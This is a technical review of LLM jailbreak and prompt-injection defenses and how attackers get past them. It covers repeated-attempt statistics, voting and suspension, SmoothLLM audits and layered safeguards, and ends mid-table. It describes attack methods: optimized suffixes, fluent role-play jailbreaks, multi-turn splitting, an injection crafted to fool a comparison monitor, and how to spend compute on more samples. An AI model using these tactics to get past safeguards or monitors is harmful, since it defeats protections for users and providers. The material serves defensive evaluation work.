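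The idea comes from a technique of the 1980s called random self-reduction, which replaces one question with several random ones. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, meaning that it keeps only the last two digits, and it gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. A user who wants 37 + 58 can avoid asking for it directly:

1. Pick a random number, say 81.
2. Ask the program for 37 + 81, which should give 18.
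3. Ask for 58 − 81, which should give 77.
4. Ask for 18 + 77, which should give 95.

The random number cancels out, so the result is 37 + 58. All three calls are right about 61% of the time (0.85³), which is worse than asking directly. But the user can repeat the procedure with new random numbers and take the most common result. With 101 repetitions, the right answer wins a majority about 99% of the time. Repeating the direct question would never help if the program always gets 37 + 58 wrong. This procedure can still work in that case because it hardly ever uses that question.

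An attacker could beat this simple version by corrupting every sum that begins with 37, because the first call always begins with 37. That would affect only about 1% of sums, so ordinary testing might miss it. A defense against deliberate backdoors must make every question look like a typical random input, whichever input the attacker has targeted.

Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for functions that are close to linear, meaning that the output changes in proportion to each input. To estimate the value at a point, the defender picks two random points on a straight line with it, chosen so that each, taken alone, is a typical random input. The model is therefore probably accurate at each one. The defender extends the line through the model's two answers to estimate the value at the original point, repeats this with other pairs, and takes the median of the estimates.

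This method needs no new training data, and the number of questions doesn't grow with the number of input variables. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 variables, the basic theorem requires the model to be accurate to within 1/20,000 on most inputs to guarantee an error of at most 1 on the chosen input. If the noise in the true data isn't malicious, an improved version magnifies errors much less.

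They also proved results for two other kinds of function:

- For functions close to a polynomial, a similar procedure works, but the errors grow very quickly with the polynomial's degree.
- For "Fourier-heavy" functions, which include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few of their inputs, the defender can build a whole clean model. The suspect model is used only to find which patterns in the input matter, and the defender measures their effects again from trustworthy data.

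All of these proofs assume that the defender knows what kind of function gives the right answers, and the main constructions assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range. The suspect model must also be accurate on average, which the defender can test. Randomized smoothing doesn't require knowing the kind of function, but it can't remove a backdoor, because it only queries the model on inputs close to the original. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all of those inputs without noticeably reducing its average accuracy.

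None of the theorems covers a language model. In the addition example, arithmetic provides the rule for combining the answers to random questions. To protect a chatbot in the same way, a defender would need a rule for using the model's responses to unrelated, random prompts to determine whether to refuse a given prompt. Goldwasser and colleagues don't offer one.

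## What repeated attempts achieve and what they cost

An attacker who is refused can usually try again, so the value of most of these defenses depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and who pays for them.

### One request, many attempts

If each attempt has an independent chance h of success, the chance of at least one success in T attempts is

1 − (1 − h)^T

| Chance per attempt (h) | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
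|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | more than 99.99% |
| 10% | 65% | more than 99.99% | practically certain |

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability h, the attacker needs 1/h attempts on average. In Best-of-N jailbreaking, introduced in 2024, the attacker submits N slightly altered copies of a request and needs only one to work.

Success over a whole set of targets rises more slowly than the formula suggests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that a strong prompt injection worked on that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had a 4.7% chance, the rates would be 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

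The gap arises because h varies between targets. Suppose a model complies 20% of the time with half of a set of requests and never with the other half. The average h is 10%. If every request had that h, ten attempts at each would break 65% of them, but here they break only 45%, and no number of attempts can break more than half. Early attempts break many of the easier requests, so those left for later attempts are mostly ones that were harder from the start.

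### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

An evaluator who wants to know what a patient attacker could do would rather not make thousands of attempts at every request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a forecasting method called SABER. It assumes that h varies between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve on the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. Its density is

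h^(α − 1) · (1 − h)^(β − 1) / B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability 1, so it equals the integral of the top line from h = 0 to h = 1. A request with success chance h survives T attempts with probability (1 − h)^T. Averaging this over the distribution only adds T to the second exponent:

∫₀¹ (1 − h)^T · h^(α − 1) · (1 − h)^(β − 1) dh / B(α, β) = B(α, β + T) / B(α, β)

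The share of requests broken within T attempts is therefore

ASR@T = 1 − B(α, β + T) / B(α, β)

For large T, the share still unbroken is roughly a constant times T^(−α). The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which Feng and colleagues chose for a simulation. It compares the results with those for a set of requests that all have the same average h.

| Attempts | Every request has h = 9.1% | h varies (α = 0.4, β = 4) |
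|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 74% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 89% |

With α = 0.4, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of requests that remain unbroken by a factor of about 2.5. Each failure is also evidence that the request is hard to break. After T failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is α / (α + β + T), so after 100 failures it is only 0.4%.

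Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 8B) and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests that would be broken within 1,000 attempts. The average error over the 12 combinations was 1.7 percentage points. The obvious alternative is to put each request's measured success rate per attempt, h, into 1 − (1 − h)^T, where T is the number of attempts. This was off by 12 points, because it treats a request with no successes in 100 attempts as unbreakable, when its true success rate might be 0.5%. For one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, 92.6% of requests were broken within 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted 89.4%, and the obvious method predicted 77.2%.

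The method can also predict how many attempts are needed to reach a given success rate. For the same type of attack on Llama, it predicted that breaking 95% of the requests would take 466 attempts per request, and the true number was 484. Feng and colleagues write that risk grows quickly when α is small, but their formula implies the opposite.

Their results show that testing each attack only once can mislead a defender about which is more dangerous when attackers can retry. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that did worse on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the other.

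### The trap model

The Beta distribution is convenient, but there was no particular reason to expect refusals to follow it. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, starts instead from a "trap model", which physicists use for particles in glass that move only by jumping over barriers. The chance that one altered version of a request gets a harmful answer is

h = exp(−a − b / τ)

where τ is the temperature, a is a fixed barrier that depends on the request, and b is a further barrier that varies randomly from one altered version to the next.

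In this model, a request's average success rate h is roughly log-normal across requests, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. A log-normal distribution has fewer requests with h extremely close to zero than a Beta distribution does. The share of requests still unbroken after T attempts should therefore fall faster and faster as T grows, instead of following a fixed power of T.

Biroli ran 10,000 attempts at each of 400 requests on two small Qwen models, and the trap model fit the results better. Its predictions of the unbroken share were off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 to 2 for the Beta law. But fitting it took 30,000 answers per request, 300 to each of 100 altered versions, to predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts. SABER is still more practical for an evaluator with a budget of 100 attempts. Most of the trap-model experiments also added noise to the embeddings, which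 an attacker can't do to a commercial model.

With a at 1.8, its average for the smaller Qwen model, the formula predicts that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts a 1% chance of success to 0.06%, but a 10% chance only to 6%. Less randomness thus removes most successes from prompts that rarely work, but a much smaller share from prompts that already work fairly often. Biroli fitted the formula at temperature 1 and used it to predict success at four other temperatures. The errors were about four to seven times smaller than those of a simpler rule in which temperature affects both barriers.

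The success of repeated attempts depends on how much requests vary in difficulty, as well as on their average difficulty. The fitted values imply that a typical altered request worked about 6% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B and 5% on Gemma 2 9B. But after 100 attempts, about 14% of the requests would be unbroken on Llama and only 4% on Gemma, because the requests varied more in difficulty on Llama. Biroli set the amount of noise separately for each model, so this doesn't show which is safer. A defender would prefer Gemma's profile if they could limit attackers to a few attempts, and Llama's otherwise.

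Very long runs can also mislead because test sets are finite. Once only the hardest request is left, the unbroken share falls exponentially, like (1 − h)^T, where h is the chance of breaking that request on each attempt and T is the number of attempts. Biroli's data suggest that this decline comes from the size of the test set, though some earlier work had treated it as a change in how attacks behave.

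Judges' mistakes also accumulate with more attempts. If a judge wrongly calls 0.5% of harmless answers harmful, 1,000 attempts will produce at least one false success for 99% of requests, even if the model never gives a harmful answer. When people checked the answers that Biroli's main judge had flagged on one model, they agreed that only 14% were harmful. They agreed with a stricter judge 79% of the time. The trap model's predictions were about as accurate with the stricter judge, but the absolute success rates are not reliable.

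### Figures for 2026 models

Anthropic is unusual in publishing success rates by number of attempts. Its September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a Gray Swan test with 1,804 ready-made prompt injections.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

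Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. The figures for Fable 5.1 are based on only five successes in about 7,100 runs. At rates this low, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so results from 15 attempts are a poor guide to results from 1,000. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection test.

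Anthropic also reports tests with an automated attacker that is harder to defend against than ready-made attacks. Gray Swan had trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the tests, and it made 200 attempts at each. The "probes" are extra detectors that check incoming material for injected instructions.

| Attacker and model | Attempts that worked | Scenarios broken | Attempts that worked, with probes | Scenarios broken, with probes |
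|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older attacker, Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 2.1% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Stronger attacker, Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |

Nine of the 40 scenarios held against 200 attempts each by the older attacker, although all 40 would almost certainly have been broken if every attempt had a 9.3% chance of success. Successes were also concentrated in the browser tests, where 29 of 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1 worked but broke only 10 of the 110 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, those 29 successes would have broken about 26 scenarios.

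In the last two rows, the probes blocked more than three quarters of the stronger attacker's successful attempts but protected only two scenarios for Fable 5.1 and none for Opus 5. A defense that stops most individual attempts can provide almost no protection against an attacker who has 200 of them.

Anthropic calls this attacker highly permissive because a real attacker wouldn't have trained on the exact deployment and would risk detection by trying so often. The Fable 5.1 results also include requests that a safety classifier passed to the older Claude Opus 4.8. In the stronger test, all the successes came through that older model.

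VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards on, the rate for 200 attempts was 57.1%. Anthropic's later test of the same kind has 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, the attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and 8 with them, so the difference may be partly luck. In the later test, two out of 2,800 attempts worked on Fable 5.1.

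Less data of this kind has been published on jailbreaks. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) covers hundreds of thousands of automated attempts on Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests. AI4I (2026), the institute whose lab built the testing software, reports that nearly all confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that revised the prompt after a refusal. Most of these jailbreaks took only one or two revisions, and further revisions added little. Fixed disguises succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. If those attempts were spread evenly, each request would have had about six, which is too few to show what many repeated attempts could achieve.

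### Better prompts or more attempts?

An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on finding a better prompt, which raises the chance h that each answer succeeds, or on sampling more answers, which raises their number T. While success is still unlikely, the overall chance is about h · T, so doubling h helps as much as doubling T, and the attacker should double whichever uses less of the budget.

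Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, found that published attacks divide their computation badly between searching for a prompt and sampling answers. Most use almost all of it on the search, then sample one answer at temperature 0. In GCG, generating that answer takes less than 0.01% of the computation. Beyer and colleagues reran five attacks on four open models, with 100 harmful requests, and sampled many answers throughout the search. They counted the total computation for searching and sampling, because otherwise extra samples would improve any attack without adding to its measured computation.

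With the same amount of computation, sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points, and it could reach the same success rate with as little as a hundredth of the computation. Sampling only at the end of the search worked about as well as sampling throughout, and both did far better than taking a single answer. Much of the search had little effect on how harmful the answers were, so harmful answers were often available early. On more robust models, the attacker had to search longer before sampling helped.

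These results are best cases, and several of the attacks require a copy of the model. Even so, a defense may look strong partly because the test samples only one answer per optimized prompt. Some models also changed places in the safety ranking when the evaluation took repeated sampling into account.

### Raising the price with a vote

When most single answers are refusals, a majority vote increases the number of attempts an attacker needs. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 10% of the time, a majority vote over five answers lowers that to about 0.9%. The expected number of attempts rises from 10 to about 117, while the defender computes five answers per attempt instead of one. Requiring all five answers to comply would raise the expected number to 100,000. But if the model wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, this stricter rule refuses 9.6% of them (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with fewer than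 one in 10,000 under the majority rule.

| Chance that one answer complies (h) | Attempts needed, single answer | Attempts needed, majority of five | Attempts needed, all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | about 102,000 | 10 billion |
| 10% | 10 | 117 | 100,000 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 6.1 | 412 |
| 60% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 13 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

When h is above one half, an attacker needs fewer attempts on average against the majority vote than against no vote. Even the strict rule adds less than one attempt on average for an attacker whose prompt works 90% of the time.

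Against a vote, an attacker does better by looking for a strong prompt than by repeating a weak one. Suppose that h, the chance that one attempt succeeds without a vote, is 90% for 1% of the prompts an attacker could try and 1% for the rest. An attacker who tries a new prompt each time needs about 53 attempts on average without a vote and 101 with a majority vote of five, so the vote only about doubles the number of attempts. If the attacker instead repeated one prompt with the same average h of 1.9%, the vote would raise the number from 53 to about 15,000. The prompt that gets through the vote is also almost certainly a strong one, which will almost always work again. This weakness is separate from the nag factor, and fixing the random seed wouldn't remove it.

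The costs also fall unevenly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a 500-token request with a 500-token answer costs 2.4 cents, and 117 attempts cost the attacker $2.81. A service that ran five copies of every request would spend an extra $96,000 per million requests, nearly all of it on people who meant no harm. List prices overstate the provider's own costs, but the imbalance would remain at any price.

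The defender can save money by generating only the start of each extra copy, since the first 20 tokens or so often reveal whether the model is refusing. If the system reads the prompt once for all the copies, four extra openings of 20 tokens add about 13% to the price of the request, compared with 400% for four full copies. An answer that starts politely and refuses later would make such a vote less reliable. The defender can also hold the vote only for prompts that a lightweight classifier flags as suspicious, although this gives the attacker a reason to make prompts look harmless.

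### Making attempts expensive

At 2.4 cents each, attempts are too cheap to deter anyone. With a rate limit of 50 requests an hour, the 10 attempts needed without a vote take 12 minutes, the 117 needed with a majority of five take over two hours, and the 100,000 needed with the strict rule take 83 days. Only the 83-day delay would discourage a serious attacker, who could shorten it by opening more accounts.

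Suspending accounts is more effective. Suppose a service suspends any account that receives ten refusals within 100 requests. The attacker uses the 10% prompt from before, and the model wrongly refuses 2% of an honest user's requests.

| Rule | Attacker succeeds before suspension | Honest user suspended within 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 65% | about 1 in 29,000 |
| Majority of five | 8% | practically never |
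| All five must comply | 0.01% | about half |

A majority vote and a suspension rule work well together. The vote turns most of the attacker's lucky successes into refusals, which count toward suspension, so the attacker would go through about 12 accounts per success instead of one or two. The vote also prevents most of the false refusals that could get honest users suspended. The strict rule stops this attacker too, but it suspends half the customers.

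Refusal rates vary between real users. A nurse who asks about overdoses all day will be refused far more than 2% of the time, and the refusals will come in clusters, so a service would probably want a person to review an account before closing it.

An attacker with many accounts can stay below any per-account limit, so the service also has to compare requests across accounts. In *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, a UK AI Security Institute project, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues report that an automated attack got past the strongest safeguards in commercial use but raised many flags during its development. They conclude that judging one conversation at a time isn't enough and that defenders need to monitor requests in batches.

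Monitoring works best against an attacker who has to search for a working prompt on the defended system, and does little against one who already has one. At h = 90%, a majority vote lets the first attempt through 99% of the time, so there may be no refusal to count. Monitoring can't help at all with a model whose weights are public, because the attacker's attempts never reach the developer.

Indirect prompt injection gets around account limits in another way. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. If each victim's assistant reads it once, the attacker gets a thousand attempts, and at h = 0.1% there is a 63% chance that at least one assistant obeys. Suspending the accounts behind these attempts would only punish the victims. The provider would instead have to notice the same hidden text in many people's mail.

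## Whether attacks break when the prompt is disturbed

SmoothLLM and related defenses protect a chatbot only against jailbreaks that stop working when the prompt changes, and some jailbreaks are much more sensitive to such changes than others.

### Why optimized suffixes break

In their first tests of GCG, Robey and colleagues edited only the gibberish suffix and left the harmful request intact. With some kinds of edit, changing one character in ten brought the attack success rate on Vicuna and Llama 2 below 1%. The suffixes were about 100 characters long, so this took around ten changes.

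GCG's search method probably explains this. It makes about 256,000 queries to produce one suffix and scores each candidate by how well that exact string works, so nothing in the search favors a string that still works with a typo. A one-character typo can also do more damage than it seems to, because it may replace a single token with two or three different ones.

However, some GCG prompts still work after being disturbed. In Lin and colleagues' tests on Qwen2.5, SmoothLLM prevented little more than a third of GCG's successes, and erase-and-check prevented less than half. Perhaps Qwen2.5 would have answered some of these requests even without the suffix, in which case breaking the suffix would make no difference.

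### A gradual decline instead of a cutoff

The original SmoothLLM guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once k characters of its suffix change. In November 2025, Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested this in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*. They used GCG and PAIR to write jailbreaks for 500 harmful requests, changed more and more characters, and measured how often the prompts still worked on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B. The success rate fell gradually and leveled off above zero. It followed a curve of the form

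success rate after i changes = A · e^(−B · i) + C

where B sets how fast the rate falls and C is the part that remains however many characters change. For GCG on Llama 2, the fitted values were A = 0.292, B = 0.376 and C = 0.013 for scattered swaps, and A = 0.165, B = 0.112 and C = 0.043 for one continuous patch. The curves give these success rates:

| Suffix characters changed | Scattered swaps | Continuous patch |
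|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 19% |
| 3 | 11% | 16% |
| 6 | 4.4% | 13% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 9.7% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 6.0% |
| No limit | 1.3% | 4.3% |

A curve like this arises if the attack depends on a few critical characters and each edit has the same chance of hitting one. For scattered swaps, that chance works out to about 31%. A patch changes neighboring characters, so it can miss all the critical ones.

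Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replaced the cutoff with a probability. They call a suffix (k, ε)-unstable if

P(the jailbreak still works, given that at least k suffix characters changed) ≤ ε

With ε = 0, any prompt with k or more changes must fail, as in the original assumption. The chance a that one altered copy gets a safe answer is then at least

a ≥ (1 − ε) · P(at least k changes land in the suffix)

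and the vote over copies works as before.

In their worked example, a company wants to stop at least 95% of GCG attacks on Llama 2 and accepts ε = 5%. The swap curve drops below 5% at six changes, so k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM swaps 24. At least six of these swaps land in the suffix 97.8% of the time, so a is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or about 93%. They suggest ten copies, which would make the vote safe more than 99.99% of the time. By their formula, two copies would already give 99.5%.

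The curves average over many prompts, but ε describes a single suffix, so the curves alone don't show how often a vote would fail. An average of 5% could mean that every suffix works on 5% of its altered copies, in which case a vote over ten copies would almost never fail. It could also mean that 5% of suffixes work on every copy and the rest on none, in which case the vote would fail for 5% of prompts, however many copies the defender made. A success rate that stops falling as the edits increase fits the second case better, although judging errors could also cause it.

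The guarantee also depends on the type of noise. With patches, the curve doesn't reach 5% until 28 characters have changed, but SmoothLLM alters only 24 in this example. A 4% limit would be impossible to meet.

The success rate fell more slowly for PAIR's fluent prompts than for GCG's, and it leveled off higher. Kumarappan and Mehrotra conclude that a defender needs a larger k against PAIR. But no k is large enough if the success rate levels off above ε.

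### An audit with fluent jailbreaks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six defenses against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. They gathered 100 prompts from more than 40 public sources, including Reddit, Discord and GitHub, and wrote some themselves. One long prompt has the model play all the survivors of a plane crash, including a chemist and a weapons manufacturer, who must trade information for food with an isolated village.

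The researchers ran the prompts on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Before looking at the results, they wrote down how each defense should fail if its assumptions didn't hold. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, labeled the answers, and three people checked some of the labels. The audit produced 13,800 records.

The table shows the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded with no defense and with four of the defenses. Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of the tokens, has the model fill in the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.

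| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | SemanticSmooth | Self-denoised | Erase-and-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 24 | 38 | 32 | 36 | 20 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 56 | 49 | 62.5 | 28 | 43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0 | 4 | 1.5 | 0 | 11 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 13.3 | 15.2 | 16.0 | 10.7 | 13.2 |

Four of the models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, so only the results for Phi-4 and Granite can show whether a defense helps. SmoothLLM made ten copies of each prompt and swapped 10% of the characters in each copy. Successful attacks rose from 24 to 38 on Phi-4 but fell from 56 to 49 on Granite.

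A fluent jailbreak doesn't depend on any one short string. The plane-crash story, when it works, does so because of the situation it describes, and a reader can still follow a story with one wrong letter in ten. The prompt also includes several versions of the instruction that the survivors will answer anything and add no warnings, so garbling one leaves the others. In the SmoothLLM formula, *k* is larger than the number of characters the defense changes, and *a* falls to about zero.

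Rewriting the prompt has a related problem, because a faithful paraphrase of a role-play attack keeps its story. Filling in masked words can undo the masking, because the most likely words often restore the role-play prompt.

In tests by Pratap and colleagues, the average success rate with erase-and-check was 13.16% whether the method could remove up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end (at most about 40, 118 and 198 tokens). This fits the idea that the harmful intent runs through the whole text, because half of a role-play prompt is usually still a role-play prompt. But three separate runs would rarely match so exactly, so the tests may have reused the same answers. The researchers also count 91 jailbreaks as missed even though every shortened version was labeled unsafe. The standard method blocks a prompt if its filter flags any version, so it's unclear how they applied it.

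Nearly half of the records (6,000) come from a different test, in which the attacker spread a request over four messages and a monitor checked the conversation without adding noise to the prompts. The monitor missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused every single-message attack, complied 76% of the time.

### Fluent attacks that noise does weaken

Other tests found that smoothing gives some protection against fluent attacks. In Lin and colleagues' tests, SmoothLLM roughly halved PAIR's success rate on Vicuna. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a smaller effect for another fluent attack. SmoothLLM lowered that attack's success rate on three small reasoning models from 96–98% to 75–85%.

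How a defense is implemented also affects how well it works. When Lin and colleagues ran SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, PAIR succeeded 42% of the time if the rewrites were chosen at random and 22% if a trained network chose them. Erase-and-check did far better in their tests than in the audit, cutting PAIR's success rate on Vicuna from 98% to 6%. A good filter can recognize a fluent jailbreak as harmful without erasing anything. However, erase-and-check also lowered Vicuna's score on the InstructionFollow test from 38.1% to 19.3%.

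### Can noise weaken a refusal?

The rise from 24 to 38 on Phi-4 suggests that SmoothLLM can make a model less safe. Pratap and colleagues think the noise leaves the story readable but damages the text that the model's safety training taught it to refuse. If a model was already close to complying, this could be enough to make it comply.

The vote can magnify a small shift in how often a model complies. Suppose a model complies with 40% of the copies of a prompt, and noise raises this to 55%. With ten copies and ties counted as safe, the chance that compliance wins the vote rises from 17% to 50%.

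The audit's statistical evidence for this effect is weak. A difference as large as the one on Phi-4 would arise by chance about 3% of the time (p ≈ 0.03), but the researchers tested SmoothLLM on six models. Multiplying p by six, a standard correction, gives about 0.19. The researchers also tested four other defenses on single prompts, for 30 comparisons in all, and made no correction. The two totals came from the same prompts, but the researchers compared them as if the prompts were different. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more sensitive and might strengthen the result.

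Some of the other results suggest a lot of random variation between runs. Erase-and-check can only block prompts, so it shouldn't make a model comply more often, yet attack successes on DeepSeek-R1 rose from 0 to 11 when it was used. The change with the strongest statistical support is an improvement on Granite, where self-denoised smoothing cut attack successes from 56% to 28% (p < 0.001, which survives the correction). However, about 7% of the runs with that defense ended in errors, which could have affected the figure.

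The audit also compares a single undefended answer with a vote over ten noisy copies of the prompt. If Phi-4 already complied with some prompts more than half the time, voting alone would have raised the success rate of those prompts. Voting over ten unaltered copies would show how much of the increase came from the noise.

*Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries* (2026) reports a second case, in which an attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 86% to 95% with SmoothLLM. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence by using random edits as an attack. The researchers made 25 versions of each of 450 harmful requests, changing about 5% of the characters in each version. The models always picked the most likely token, so only the edits could change the answer. Success rates rose on Llama 3, Phi 3 and Qwen 2, with the largest increase for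 each model between 11 and 21 percentage points. The researchers suggest that the edits break words into unusual tokens, leaving the request understandable to the model but unlike the examples in its safety training.

This attacker needs only some of the versions to work, whereas a jailbreak has to work on more than half of the copies to get past SmoothLLM. When the models sampled their answers, random edits mostly lowered the success rate compared with 25 tries at the unedited request, although deleting characters still raised it on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Phi 3. Noise can clearly weaken some refusals, but it's much less certain that it often weakens them in enough copies to change a vote.

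### Attackers who plan for the noise

Pratap and colleagues used prompts that were already in circulation and didn't adapt them to the defenses. If a defense failed against these prompts, an attacker who knows how the defense works should do at least as well. But if a defense held, the audit doesn't show that it would hold against such an attacker.

When Lin and colleagues ran PAIR directly against SmoothLLM, the attack's success rate rose from 52% to 60% on Vicuna, from 24% to 28% on Qwen2.5 and from 34% to 40% on GPT-3.5. The increases are modest, but PAIR is a general method that wasn't designed to find prompts that survive noise.

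In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tailored attacks to 12 recent defenses and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, but none of the 12 was a smoothing defense. The closest was MELON, which compares two runs of an agent. They used their knowledge of its design to raise the attack success rate on Llama 3.3 70B to 95%. Their injection told any system that was only summarizing the file to ignore the hidden instructions, so the second run didn't reveal the attack. An attack tailored as carefully to SmoothLLM would probably do much better than PAIR did.

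### Testing a new attack for fragility

A defender can expect character-level smoothing to stop most ready-made suffixes optimized against an undefended model. Robey and colleagues found that it also cut the success rates of two related suffix attacks, RandomSearch and AmpleGCG, to near zero. Its benefit against fluent jailbreaks ranges from substantial to none, and a defender can't predict it without testing.

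To find out whether a new attack is fragile enough, a defender could do the following:

1. Collect prompts that reliably jailbreak the undefended model.
2. Make 100 altered copies of each, using the same noise as the real defense, and submit the unaltered prompt 100 times for comparison.
3. Have people check a sample of the judge's labels, since some judges count confused replies to garbled prompts as jailbreaks.
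4. Work out the share of harmful answers separately for each prompt.
5. Run the attack again with the defense in place, keep the prompts that get through, and repeat the measurements on them.

The fourth step avoids the problem with averages in the (k, ε) guarantee. If 20% of a prompt's altered copies get harmful answers, a vote over ten copies lets the prompt through 0.6% of the time, but if 60% do, it gets through 63% of the time. The defender therefore needs to know for how many prompts the rate of harmful answers stays well below one half. The fifth step matters most for a public service, because attackers will keep and share the prompts that still work when noise is added.

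## Whether models and safeguards fail on different inputs

Voting over several models or stacking several safeguards helps much less if they tend to fail on the same inputs. Designers often assume that defenses that work in different ways will fail on different inputs, but few have tested this.

### The chance that two defenses fail together

Suppose an attack has to get past two defenses. The first fails on a share p₁ of attack prompts and the second on a share p₂. The share on which both fail is

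p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is now the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the defenses fail independently. If they fail equally often, it is 1 when they fail on exactly the same prompts. The table shows two defenses that each fail 20% of the time.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both fail | Share of the first defense's failures that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
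| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

When the two defenses' failures have a correlation of 0.6, more than three times as many attacks get through as would if the failures were independent. The second defense still helps, but much less than its designer probably expected.

With three or more defenses, the correlations between pairs aren't enough to predict how often a majority vote fails. If three defenses each fail 20% of the time and every pair has a correlation of 0.6, the vote could fail anywhere between 13.6% and 26.4% of the time. The rate is lowest when shared failures always involve all three defenses, and highest when they are spread over different pairs. At 26.4%, the vote does worse than a single defense. If all three failed independently, the vote would fail 10.4% of the time.

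### Programs written separately

Software engineers faced this problem long before chatbots. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote over the outputs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 tests and was then run on a million more.

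Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 expected if they failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two tests, eight programs failed. Some of the shared failures involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer in borderline cases because of rounding.

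*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI, using five coding systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common mistake was calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Models from different companies made this mistake in all three languages.

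Voting still helped, since a single program failed 387 tests on average and a majority vote of three failed 131. But one program failed 10,469 tests, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, so a developer who could identify and drop the worst program would gain much less from voting.

### Seven safeguards around one model

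In August 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* reported a similar test of seven chatbot safeguards. The researchers placed them around Vicuna 7B and tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests. Their main attack, in the style of AutoDAN, used a genetic search to recombine ready-made sentences placed before the request. The second, like PAIR, had a language model rewrite the request after each reply. Both attacks took account of the safeguard they faced. The researchers also sent 100 harmless requests to count false refusals.

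| Safeguard | Genetic attack succeeds | Rewriting attack succeeds | False refusals |
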